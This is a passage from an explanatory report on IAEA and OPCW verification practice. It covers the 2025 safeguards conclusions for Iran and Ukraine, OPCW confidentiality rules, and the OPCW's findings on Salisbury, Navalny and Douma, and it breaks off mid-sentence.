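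Because of these other measures, the figures in the table are not estimates of how well real safeguards work. A determined thief could also be harder to detect than the calculation assumes, for example by taking a little at a time or falsifying the measurements. And the yearly conclusion covers a whole state, which may have dozens of facilities with different strengths and weaknesses.

The calculation also helps to explain why the agency does not treat an alarm as an accusation. If inspectors tested 100 plants that had diverted nothing, with a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect about five alarms. The 21 discrepancies in the restricted report for 2019 are therefore compatible with its finding of no diversion, provided the agency followed up each case properly.

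The IAEA does not publish the probability of detection at individual plants. This secrecy is well justified, because a government could use the figures to choose which of its own plants would be the best to steal nuclear material from. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much assurance the IAEA's conclusion provides in any one case.

### Iran in 2025

The IAEA refused to draw a conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several Iranian facilities. This differs from its rule on small quantities protocols because the agency had a right to inspect in Iran but could not exercise it.

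The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from earlier operating records. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, so Iran had about ten. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

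The IAEA warned Iran for months before declining to draw a conclusion. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. According to its later report to the Board (IAEA, 2026), it was already telling Iran by the end of July 2025 that verification was overdue. In November the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer the material went unverified, the greater the risk that the agency could give no assurance about it. On 29 January 2026 it told Iran in a letter that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that no one had diverted the declared material. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable.

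By June 2026 the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the attacked facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2026). Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record, from inspections, cameras and seals, of where material is and whether anyone has moved it. When the record breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again and find out what happened during the gap.

None of this shows that Iran diverted the uranium. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". But bomb damage does not fully explain the lack of access, because 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors reached only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr in the months before the June 2026 report. New attacks in February 2026 also stopped all inspections for a time.

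The Board acted on the agency's refusal to draw a conclusion about Iran. On 10 June 2026 it adopted a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, that cited the restricted yearly report and repeated its finding on Iran. The Board published the resolution the same day, under the same title as the Director General's report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

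The Board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement is separate from the agency's later refusal to draw a conclusion about whether anyone had diverted the declared uranium. According to its own resolution, the Board made the finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The agency had not yet lost track of the declared uranium. The Arms Control Association instead dated the finding to June 2026 and attributed it to the lack of access after the attacks.

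Access remained a problem. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a confidential IAEA report in mid-November described a plant that Iran had not let inspectors visit and whose design plans it had not shown them. Unless this changes, the IAEA will face similar difficulties in reaching its conclusion for 2026.

### Ukraine in 2025

Ukraine received a conclusion for 2025, but not the broader conclusion. According to the European Union, the IAEA could not verify some of the nuclear material Ukraine had declared, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. The agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. Australia's delegation credited the inspectors' fieldwork with making any conclusion possible.

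The wording fairly avoids blaming Ukraine for the effects of a Russian invasion. Ukraine's case also shows that a government can lose the strongest conclusion without doing anything wrong, so someone who read only the list of states, without the explanation, might put Ukraine in the same class as a country that had refused to answer questions.

But Ukraine's 2025 case is hard to reconcile with two others. In 2019 inspectors missed a planned check on declared material in Sevastopol, and Ukraine still received the broader conclusion. In 2025 Ukraine lost that conclusion because of unverified material, although the agency could still draw a conclusion about declared material. In Iran, declared material went unverified, and the agency drew no conclusion about that material.

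There are reasonable explanations for the difference. The war has affected much more of Ukraine than the occupation of Crimea had by 2019. Iran's missing material includes about ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, and Iran was refusing access while Ukraine was cooperating. But because the IAEA has no public rule for how much declared material can go unverified before a conclusion has to change, outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard in all three decisions.

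### The dispute over the state-level concept

Governments have argued for years about how much freedom the agency should have to make judgements like these. In the 1990s it planned its inspections mainly by the Safeguards Criteria, which specified the checks for each type of facility, so two countries with the same kind of reactor could expect much the same treatment. But inspectors could complete every required check at declared plants and learn little about the rest of the country.

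The agency began to consider each state as a whole in the early 1990s, and since 2004 it has called this approach the state-level concept. It looks at all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together and adapts its checks to them, instead of starting from a list of facilities. The approach includes acquisition path analysis.

The concept became politically contentious in 2012, when the General Conference asked the secretariat to explain it. Russia was the most prominent critic, and other governments shared some of its concerns. The critics feared that officials' opinions of a country would replace criteria that applied equally to all states. A state might face more inspections because the agency distrusted it, or because a rival government had supplied damaging intelligence. The state would also find the extra inspections hard to contest, because there would be no fixed number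 that it could show the agency had exceeded.

The secretariat's list of factors it considers gave the critics some support. Several are technical, such as the state's nuclear facilities and the abilities of its accounting authority. Others include how the state cooperates with the IAEA and the agency's past experience there. These are relevant because a state that delays inspectors may have something to hide, but they are harder to measure, and a government on bad terms with the agency could suspect it of judging the state on political grounds.

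The secretariat sent the Board a first report in August 2013, but many members still had questions. It held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014, and in August it gave the Board the supplementary document. The IAEA made several replies there:

- The concept created no new rights or duties for states or the agency, and did not change the interpretation of existing ones.
- The basic objectives would be the same for all states with the same type of agreement, and the secretariat would use uniform procedures to turn them into plans.
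- Accounting for nuclear material, and checking the accounts in the field, would remain the core of safeguards.
- Inspectors would concentrate on technical objectives instead of "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities".

The secretariat also argued that it needed to use its resources better. Over the previous five years the amount of material under safeguards had grown by 14%, and the agency had taken on 136 more facilities and other locations. Only 53 states had their own state-level approaches at that time, and all of them already had the broader conclusion. The plan to extend the approaches to other states made the argument urgent.

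These replies answer the legal objection better than the one about judgement. Two groups of analysts could follow the same procedure and still disagree about how quickly a country could build a secret enrichment plant. If one group estimated 18 months and the other three years, the first would classify the path as near term and the second as medium term, and the country could receive fewer checks under the second estimate.

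To address this problem, the secretariat ran a project from 2019 to 2023 to make the analyses more consistent. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped it define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. The Russian and Brazilian governments may still have had concerns, but because outside experts helped, the estimates no longer depend only on the views of individual IAEA analysts.

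According to the IAEA, the revised procedure has given consistent and reproducible results. In almost all the states where the agency has used it, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, and it rose slightly in the few others. This is evidence against the fear that the concept would lead to many new inspections. It is weaker evidence that the agency treats states equally, because the claim of consistency comes from the secretariat, and the approach for each state is an internal document, so a government cannot compare its own with its neighbour's.

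The older system was not neutral either, because applying the same checks to every reactor would put great effort into countries with many reactors and little reason to cheat, leaving the agency less to search for secret plants. Some judgement about where to look is hard to avoid, and standard estimates with several layers of review are a reasonable way to limit it.

One advantage of fixed criteria was that the IAEA could report at how many facilities it had met its inspection goals, and governments could follow that figure from year to year. A judgement about a whole state does not produce a comparable score. This may partly explain the loss of detail that FDD complained about in the members' report.

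## What does the OPCW keep confidential, and what does it publish?

The OPCW's secretariat sends each member government information about the other members' chemical plants, and the governments judge for themselves whether everyone is complying. The OPCW has no equivalent of the IAEA's yearly conclusions. It publishes worldwide totals and more detailed facts about a few countries.

The basic rules are in the Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds all 193 members. Most of the detail is in a separate Policy on Confidentiality, which the members adopted in 1997 and the OPCW has since revised (OPCW, 2017).

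### How the OPCW classifies information

A state can make information confidential, without giving a reason, if it supplied the information and the information concerns it. The Director General can also declare information confidential if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to harm the state concerned or the working of the convention. The Director General must weigh the possible damage to a government, company or individual, and any advantage that someone could gain, against the needs of verification and the benefits of telling people how the convention is working.

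The amount of harm then determines the level of classification:

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Examples | Who may see it inside the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention, a state, a company or an individual | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers | Staff who need it for their work |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, agreements on individual facilities, unpublished details of production processes | Staff who need it, if the permission refers to their particular duties |
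| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their results, site plans, process diagrams, customer lists | Staff who need it, with written permission for each case |

The state that submits a declaration chooses which of the three classification levels applies. Similar declarations about similar plants could therefore have different levels, one Restricted and the other Highly Protected. The secretariat cannot change a declaration's level without the state's written consent, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. But the policy forbids states to use classification to hide a violation or to withhold data that the convention entitles other members to receive.

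A document's classification level determines how carefully readers must protect it. A separate decision determines who can read it, so a highly classified document may still have many readers. For example, a Highly Protected declaration may go to every member government, while a Restricted working paper may never leave the secretariat.

Within the secretariat, access to confidential information depends on need to know, and rank alone gives nobody a right to it. The Director General makes the final decision about who needs to know what. Each job description specifies what the holder may see, and the secretariat records each time a staff member consults a confidential document. It must also notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see that state's confidential information.

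### What happens to one plant's data

Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol for the ink trade in amounts large enough to declare. Its information would pass through several stages:

1. The company reports its production to its own government. The government declares the plant to the OPCW and marks the declaration, for example, as Protected.
2. The secretariat checks the declaration and sends a redacted version to the other member governments.
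3. Inspectors visit the plant. They may read process diagrams and customer lists there, but often cannot take them away. If they happen to see something sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, they must not record it. They may even have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, because traces of a chemical can reveal how the company makes it.
4. The inspectors write a report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. They have to consult the government about the contents, but it cannot make them remove a fact that they still consider relevant after that.
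5. The secretariat adds the visit to its worldwide total of inspections for the year and publishes the total.

The OPCW's annex entitles every member to declarations, general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, and any other information that the convention says all members should have. Governments receive redacted versions of the declarations twice a year, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025). The declarations are probably redacted because the convention makes only some details about each plant available to other governments.

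The secretariat can send these documents, including the most highly classified, through an encrypted online system. By the end of April 2025, 67 of the 193 members had registered to use it. The others still rely on older methods, such as diplomatic mail. Only 4% of the system's users came from African states. These figures are a reason to doubt that all 193 members study the data closely, though they don't prove that the unregistered governments leave it unread.

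### How information can reach the public

The annex starts from a ban on publishing anything the OPCW obtains in carrying out the convention, and then makes three exceptions:

- The OPCW may publish general information about how the convention is working, in line with decisions by its members. The decisions can come from the Conference of the States Parties, which is the yearly meeting of all members, or from the Executive Council, a body of 41 states that oversees the OPCW between those meetings.
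- It may publish any information with the express consent of the state that the information concerns.
- It may release classified information through special procedures, if the convention requires this.

The policy lets the Director General apply the first two exceptions. The Director General may release general information that does not concern any particular state, facts about the OPCW as an organisation, and unclassified information about a state that has asked for or agreed to its publication. The Council or the Conference must decide whether to release anything else.

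The special procedures are mainly for passing classified information to bodies such as the United Nations Security Council. The policy is not entirely clear about whether a state can block this. One paragraph lets the OPCW's Executive Council or its Conference of the States Parties decide whether to release the information when the state has not agreed. Another requires the Director General to obtain the state's written consent, which the state may not withhold to escape its obligations. A government could therefore argue that the OPCW may not release classified information about it without its consent.

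Unclassified OPCW documents, including declassified ones, still need clearance before they can be made public. Odette Melono, then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, announced a new label for unclassified material, "OPCW OFFICIAL", in a speech to the body that settles disputes over confidentiality (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The label means only that a document is not in one of the three confidential classes, not that it is ready for publication.

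A state can also publish information about itself. British law requires the government to report to Parliament every year, and the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the UK's declarations and inspections. The OPCW can also publish its own work if the state concerned consents. In 2024, the secretariat published a full report on a tear gas incident in Ukraine because Ukraine asked it to.

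A state can use the same control to keep its name out of the OPCW's reports. Eight states have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, but the reports name only seven. The eighth asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected, so it appears as "a State Party". Outside experts generally identify it as South Korea.

### The published reports and the classified one

The OPCW's main public account of its work is a yearly report on the implementation of the convention. It also publishes shorter documents and sends governments a classified report on verification.

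| Document | Readers | What it contains about industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on implementation | Anyone | Worldwide totals for plants, inspections, trade and problems |
| Summary of verification activities | Anyone | Similar totals, with a breakdown by region in the 2018 edition |
| Notes on the submission of declarations | Anyone | Which states submitted which kinds of declaration, and when |
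| Verification Implementation Report | Member governments | A classified account of the year's verification work |

The Verification Implementation Report is probably one of the "general reports" that the annex requires the secretariat to give every member. It is classified, so outsiders cannot compare it line by line with the public versions the way they can with the IAEA's leaked report for 2019.

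The summaries are partly for governments without representatives in The Hague and partly for the public. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) shows how inspections varied by region. Asia had 58% of the industrial sites open to inspection but received 42% of the inspections, while the group of Western European and other states had 32% of the sites and received 39%. Half of all industry inspections took place in seven countries, which the summary does not name. It gives the number of countries inspectors visited as 42 in one place and 43 in another.

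The OPCW's (2025) annual report for 2024, issued in November 2025, gives figures on how closely inspectors watch different parts of the industry. The "other" plants in the table below make organic chemicals that are not on any of the three schedules. The last column shows how long it would take to inspect every site once at the 2024 rate.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to inspect them all once |
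|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

These figures are only averages, because inspectors do not visit the sites in turn. The averages still show that the OPCW concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals, and that a typical plant in the largest group might operate for decades without a visit.

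The report is also fairly open about problems, though it does not identify the states or plants involved. Eleven of the 200 industry inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, the inspectors recommended that the state provide further information in its declarations. At three plants, they discovered that a mistake in the declaration had led them to a site they had no right to inspect.

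Trade figures were worse. When one member exports a listed chemical to another, the two governments' declarations should match. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals were large enough that both sides had to declare them, and 567 of these (70%) showed discrepancies. Many could have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left one country in December and arrived in another in January. But a state that wanted to divert chemicals would find it easier to do so among hundreds of unexplained discrepancies. The secretariat is trying to resolve them with the 89 states involved, which the report does not name.

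### What a reader can learn about one country

The section on industry in the report for 2024 does not name a single country. To find out anything about the chemical industry in, say, the United Kingdom, a reader has to combine the report with other documents. The most useful is the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which lists the declarations from each state. Together, they answer some basic questions about British industry in 2024:

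| Question | What the two documents reveal |
|---|---|
| What kinds of site did it declare? | Schedule 1 facilities, Schedule 2 plants and other chemical plants, but no Schedule 3 plants |
| Did it declare them on time? | Yes, on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline |
| How many sites did it have? | Between one and five Schedule 1 facilities, with no figures for the other types |
| Which companies owned them, where were they, and what did they make? | Nothing |
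| Did inspectors visit any of them? | Nothing |
| Did inspectors find problems? | Nothing |
| Did its trade figures match those of its partners? | Nothing |

The range of one to five follows from the yearly report's totals, though neither document gives it. The report counts 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. Each of those states must have at least one, which leaves four, so no state can have more than five. The secretariat's totals can therefore reveal a little about individual states when the numbers are small, but this arithmetic is useless for the thousands of ordinary chemical plants.

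The report does mention the United Kingdom elsewhere, as one of six countries where inspectors checked old chemical weapons (those made before 1946). In general, the OPCW publishes far more about weapons than about industry. In its report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) named the American plants that destroyed the country's last declared weapons and gave the dates they finished. It also listed 20 documents the United States submitted during the year and counted three rocket motors destroyed at an arsenal in Alabama.

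A government that is destroying its weapons wants other countries to know, and can agree to publish the details. Chemical companies have no such reason to want publicity, but the OPCW could protect them and still publish, for example, how many inspections each country received. It probably keeps this confidential partly because governments want to avoid embarrassment, as with the figures that the IAEA withholds.

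### Facts without a verdict

The OPCW secretariat publishes nothing like the IAEA's list of states with the broader conclusion. It comes closest in its report for 2024, where it states that its industry inspections recorded no "uncertainties", meaning unresolved questions about compliance. This applies only to the 200 sites that inspectors visited, out of more than 5,000 open to inspection.

The OPCW's rules explain much of the difference. The annex limits inspection reports to facts and requires the secretariat to send governments the data they need "to be assured of the continued compliance" of other members. Governments receive this data so that they can reach their own view. The summary for 2018 likewise describes its purpose as "factual reporting". If a government suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an explanation, raise the matter in the Executive Council or request a challenge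 inspection of the other state.

The secretariat does make some judgements. The policy mentions its evaluations of declarations and inspection reports, which are normally Protected. Under the convention, the Director General must also inform the Council if an inspection leaves uncertainties that the state cannot clear up, or if the facts suggest a violation. When a dispute is serious enough, the secretariat publishes a verdict on a named state. The yearly report for 2024, for example, repeated its assessment that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. Investigations of chemical attacks have their own procedures and also reach conclusions. The contrast with the IAEA therefore holds for the OPCW's routine work, but not for all of its work.

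This approach helps protect the secretariat's credibility. If a country turns out to have had a secret weapons programme, nobody can point to a yearly statement in which the secretariat cleared it. The secretariat also avoids disputes like the one the IAEA had over the state-level concept, and governments do not have to accept a conclusion without seeing any of the data behind it.

The disadvantage is that it relies on governments to act on what they know. A government may stay silent because it lacks chemists to study the data, does not want to reveal its intelligence, or values its relations with the country it suspects. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2018, 2023 or 2024. The public cannot tell whether nobody had serious suspicions or whether those who did preferred to pursue them in private.

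Facts can also mislead readers when nobody explains what they imply. The OPCW reports that it has verified the destruction of 100% of declared chemical weapons. This is accurate, but the word "declared" is an important limit, as it is in the IAEA's conclusions. Readers could easily think that OPCW members have no chemical weapons left, yet in the same yearly report the OPCW warns that Syria may have had large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that it never declared.

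The public learns less about most countries from the OPCW than from the IAEA. The IAEA's standard sentences leave a lot out, but they name a country and make a claim about it that later evidence could disprove. The OPCW publishes useful evidence about the system as a whole, but almost nothing that would let an outsider judge whether a particular country is complying.

### What happens when a secret gets out

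The policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whether or not it was deliberate or caused harm. The Director General has to investigate if a state alleges a breach, or if there are other good reasons to suspect one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Director General first checks whether there is enough evidence to justify a full investigation. If there is, and the breach affects a state's interests, the Executive Council must be told.
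2. While the investigation continues, the Director General can restrict a suspected employee's access to information or suspend them.
3. The Director General writes two versions of a report on the findings. The full version goes to those directly involved, and any member can ask for the other, which leaves out confidential details. If the investigation takes more than three months, those entitled to the full report, apart from the suspects, should get an update.
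4. The Director General decides how to respond. Current staff can face disciplinary action, and former staff can lose benefits or be barred from working for the OPCW again. In serious cases the Director General can lift a person's legal immunity, so that a national court can try them.

Governments can also breach confidentiality, since they receive much of the data. If one does, the Director General can ask the Council to act but cannot punish the government.

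Companies have the weakest position, even though their secrets were one of the main reasons for the rules. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret cannot expect compensation from it. A company also has no right to demand an investigation and has to persuade its government to allege a breach.

A state dissatisfied with the Director General's report can take the case to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality (the Confidentiality Commission). According to the OPCW, the Commission has 20 seats, divided equally among five regional groups. Its members are experts in fields such as law, the chemical industry and data security, and they serve in a personal capacity. The Commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW, disputes between two states if both choose to use it,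 and other disputes that the Conference refers to it.

The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to this. A state that accuses the OPCW itself of leaking its secrets therefore cannot get a binding ruling.

There is no sign that the Commission has ever settled a dispute. In May 2016 the OPCW (2016) said that nobody had asked the Commission to settle one since its creation in 1997. The evidence for later years is less direct. The OPCW's web page *Confidentiality Commission* lists no settlement among the body's documents, although the only meeting reports there date from 1997 and 1998. In her May 2024 speech, Melono described plans for a mock case to practise conciliation and arbitration, and mentioned real disputes only as a possibility.

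This does not prove that the OPCW keeps secrets well. A government may not know that a secret has leaked, or may be unable to trace the leak to the OPCW. It may also prefer to complain privately, because taking a case to the Commission could mean explaining the secret to more people. The members elected for 2023 to 2025 included citizens of China, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and a government worried about espionage might hesitate to put its case to all of them.

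## How does the OPCW publish findings on chemical attacks, and why was Douma disputed?

The OPCW publishes far more about a country when someone has used a chemical weapon there. Its reports on attacks describe places, victims and laboratory results, and since 2020 some have named the attacker. How much the public learns depends largely on who asked for the investigation.

### Salisbury and Navalny

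On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey, in the English city of Salisbury. The United Kingdom blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The British government asked the OPCW for a "technical assistance visit", in which the secretariat helps a member state identify a chemical. The team took blood from the three patients, collected samples around the city and received portions of samples that British officials had taken earlier.

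The OPCW's public account, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), is less than two pages long. In it, the secretariat confirmed the British findings on the identity of the chemical and added that it was very pure, but left the chemical's name and structure to a classified report for member states. According to the OPCW, the United Kingdom had asked it to share the full report with every member state and make the summary public.

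The chemical's name became public anyway. The secretariat presented the classified report to the Executive Council on 18 April, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). In a statement to that session, published by the UK government as *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, the British delegation called the chemical a Novichok, one of a family of military nerve agents.

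The public therefore learned the chemical's name from Britain, the accuser, while the OPCW confirmed only that Britain had identified it correctly. This was better evidence than it may seem, because Russia, as a member, could read the classified report and could have exposed the British if they had told the public one name and the OPCW another. Instead, Russia complained in a statement that the United Nations (2018) circulated that Britain had kept the name out of the summary.

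Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight in August 2020 and was soon in a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for help on 4 September but limited the OPCW team to taking samples from Navalny and shared no other information. Britain, by contrast, had shared its own findings with the OPCW team in the Salisbury case.

| | Salisbury, 2018 | Navalny, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
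| Samples | Blood from three people, samples from the city, portions of British samples | Navalny's blood and urine |
| Public finding | The chemical was the one the British had identified, and was very pure | The chemical blocked an enzyme that nerves need, and resembled two listed groups of Novichok agents but was not itself listed |
| Left to the classified report | The chemical's name and structure | The biomarkers, which are the traces that the chemical left in the body |
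| Release requested by the host | Full report to all members, summary to the public | Summary to all members and the public |
| Who did it | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The entries on Navalny come from the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) and its announcement (2020) of Germany's request. The difference in the fourth row matters because Germany asked for general release of only the summary, which did not give every government the means to check the summary against the full report.

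Keeping the nerve agent's structure secret is easy to defend in Navalny's case. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Arms Control Association, 2020) explains that the ban on chemical weapons covers even unlisted chemicals, but that listing an agent obliges states to declare it. A recipe for an unlisted agent would therefore be particularly useful to a government that wanted to avoid declaring it. The argument for secrecy is weaker for the Salisbury agent, which the Arms Control Association could later name as A-234.

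The host state can also ask the secretariat to declassify a document later. Germany did this in July 2021 with its original letter requesting the visit, and the OPCW (2021) published the letter within a week.

These summaries worked fairly well because the OPCW only had to identify the chemical, and anyone who doubted the answer could look at other evidence. Maire (2022), in *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a report for a Council of Europe committee, counted five separate tests that confirmed the poisoning. At Douma, the OPCW had to establish what had happened in two buildings during a war, and much of the evidence was gone before investigators could examine it.

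### What the OPCW found at Douma in 2019

Douma is a city about ten kilometres from Damascus. In April 2018 it was the last part of the surrounding district that opposition fighters still held, and Syrian forces were trying to retake it with Russian support. On the evening of 7 April, residents reported a gas attack. First responders said about 40 people had died. The armed group in control of the city negotiated its surrender the next morning.

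Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack to blame the Syrian army. According to a leaked draft report posted by the investigative website Bellingcat (2020), Syria asked the OPCW to investigate, and Russia welcomed the request. On 14 April, before the inspectors had reached either building, the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian military sites in response to the attack.

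The investigators belonged to the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. They visited the first building two weeks after the attack and the second four days later, while Russian military police handled security. At the first, they found a yellow gas cylinder on the roof, above a hole. At the second, they found another cylinder that had apparently come through the roof and was lying on a bed. They collected 64 samples from the two buildings, interviewed witnesses, and commissioned outside experts to study the damage.

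The mission's final report of 1 March 2019 was public, and *Letter dated 4 March 2019 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2019) forwarded it to the United Nations Security Council. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, a term that covers both chlorine gas and the active ingredient of bleach. It was "likely" chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the gas had come from the cylinders. The mission found no sign of nerve agents.

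The OPCW uses "reasonable grounds" as the standard of proof in all its recent attack investigations in Syria. Investigators meet this standard when they have enough reliable information to support a conclusion. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and the OPCW does not express it as a probability. The OPCW (2023) has stressed that its investigators are not a court and that only its member states can make a final finding that a country has broken the convention.

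### The leaks and the inquiry

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British-based critics, published an internal OPCW document, the executive summary of an "engineering assessment" of the two cylinders. It was written by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, and dated two days before the final report. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The blog post *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) noted that the final report did not mention the assessment.

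A leaked email followed in November. The New Arab's *In face of whistleblower claims, chemical watchdog defends Syria attack report* presents both leaks as challenges to the finding that chlorine was used. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told its members that individuals in any thorough inquiry would "express subjective views" and that he stood by the conclusion.

Arias had opened an inquiry in July 2019. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) called the two former officials Inspectors A and B, and A had written the engineering assessment. The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but both inspectors declined to take part, according to the Reuters article *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. The inquiry found that their breaches of confidentiality were deliberate and serious.

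In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, a briefing to member states, Melono (2020) said she had led the inquiry as senior investigating officer, with two outside investigators assisting her. The OPCW had described the inquiry as the work of independent investigators from outside the organisation, which was only partly true. The OPCW's confidentiality policy allows this arrangement, but the arrangement meant that the organisation's second most senior official was investigating two of its most damaging critics.

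The inquiry was also limited to who had disclosed documents without permission. It did not address whether Henderson was right about the cylinders, and the OPCW did not answer that question in public for another three years.

### The 2023 report

In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave its secretariat the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its report on Douma on 27 January 2023. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The rooftop cylinder broke open and killed 43 people whom the team could name, while the other leaked slowly into an empty building.

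| Question | 2019 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| What was the chemical? | Likely chlorine gas | Chlorine gas |
| Did it come from the cylinders? | Possibly | Yes, in both buildings |
| Who was responsible? | Outside the mission's mandate | The Syrian air force, with the helicopter under the control of an elite army unit, the Tiger Forces |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds |

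The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and consulted ten outside experts and specialists. It was never able to enter Syria. The Syrian government did not answer its requests, and told the OPCW in July 2021 that an airstrike had destroyed both cylinders. Russia replied that the OPCW's members had exceeded their powers in creating the team, and sent no evidence.

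The investigators began with several scenarios, including staging, and explained in the report why they rejected each one. They also reported that they could not establish whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders, or who had given the order. Some sources linked a particular radio call sign to the attack, but the time of the supposed radio message did not fit. At least two sources said that Syrian officers at the airbase had discussed using chlorine that evening. The team called this information credible but could not corroborate it well enough to rely on it.

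### The critics' argument

The critics' case predates the 2023 report. Its fullest early statement is the *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, whose authors accused the OPCW of helping to cover up a staged attack that used the bodies of civilians. Combined with the later leaks, the argument has three main premises:

1. The OPCW suppressed dissent among its own inspectors.
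2. The 2019 report left out important tests and expert opinions.
3. Outsiders cannot check the evidence, so they have to take the OPCW's word for it.

If all three are true, they are good reasons to distrust the 2019 report, but much weaker reasons to believe that anyone staged the attack.

### Did the OPCW suppress dissent?

Responding for the OPCW, Arias told member states that Henderson's document dealt with possible responsibility for the attack, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and that it should go to the new attribution team. After the inquiry, Arias said the two inspectors were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to an Associated Press article on infonews.ca. The inquiry also found that Henderson had worked on the cylinders against his superiors' advice, and that Inspector B had left the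 OPCW in August 2018, seven months before the final report. The Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper sympathetic to the critics, reported both findings in *Chemical weapons watchdog denies sexing up dossier*.

The point about Inspector B's departure is reasonable, because someone who left in August could not have seen all the later evidence. But it does not address complaints about how managers edited the interim report, which came out in July.

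The argument about the mandate is harder to accept. The 2019 report included expert calculations of the cylinders' speed when they hit the buildings, and a scenario in which one bounced onto the bed. If those calculations were within the mandate, it is difficult to see why an inspector's contrary calculation was not. The mission could have published Henderson's view and explained why it disagreed.

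The public record therefore shows that some inspectors disagreed and that the final report left out Henderson's assessment, but it cannot show why. Readers can compare Bellingcat's copy of the June 2018 draft with the official interim report, which the United Nations (2018) circulated, and see how the wording changed. Only internal emails, comments on drafts and testimony from those involved could show whether managers made the changes for scientific or political reasons. Some of that material has leaked, but the complete record is confidential.

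### Did the 2019 report leave out key evidence?

This premise is partly true, because the 2019 report did omit an important result, though one that would have strengthened its case. The best evidence is a footnote in the 2023 report, where the team acknowledged that one of the OPCW's designated laboratories had reported a "chlorine signature" in conifer wood from Douma that the 2019 report did not assess. The signature is a combination of two chemicals, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, that appears when chlorine gas reacts with the wood.

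The signature also counts against staging. The obvious way to fake a chlorine attack would be to spread household bleach, which leaves some of the same traces. The 2023 team's chemist identified two tests that could tell them apart:

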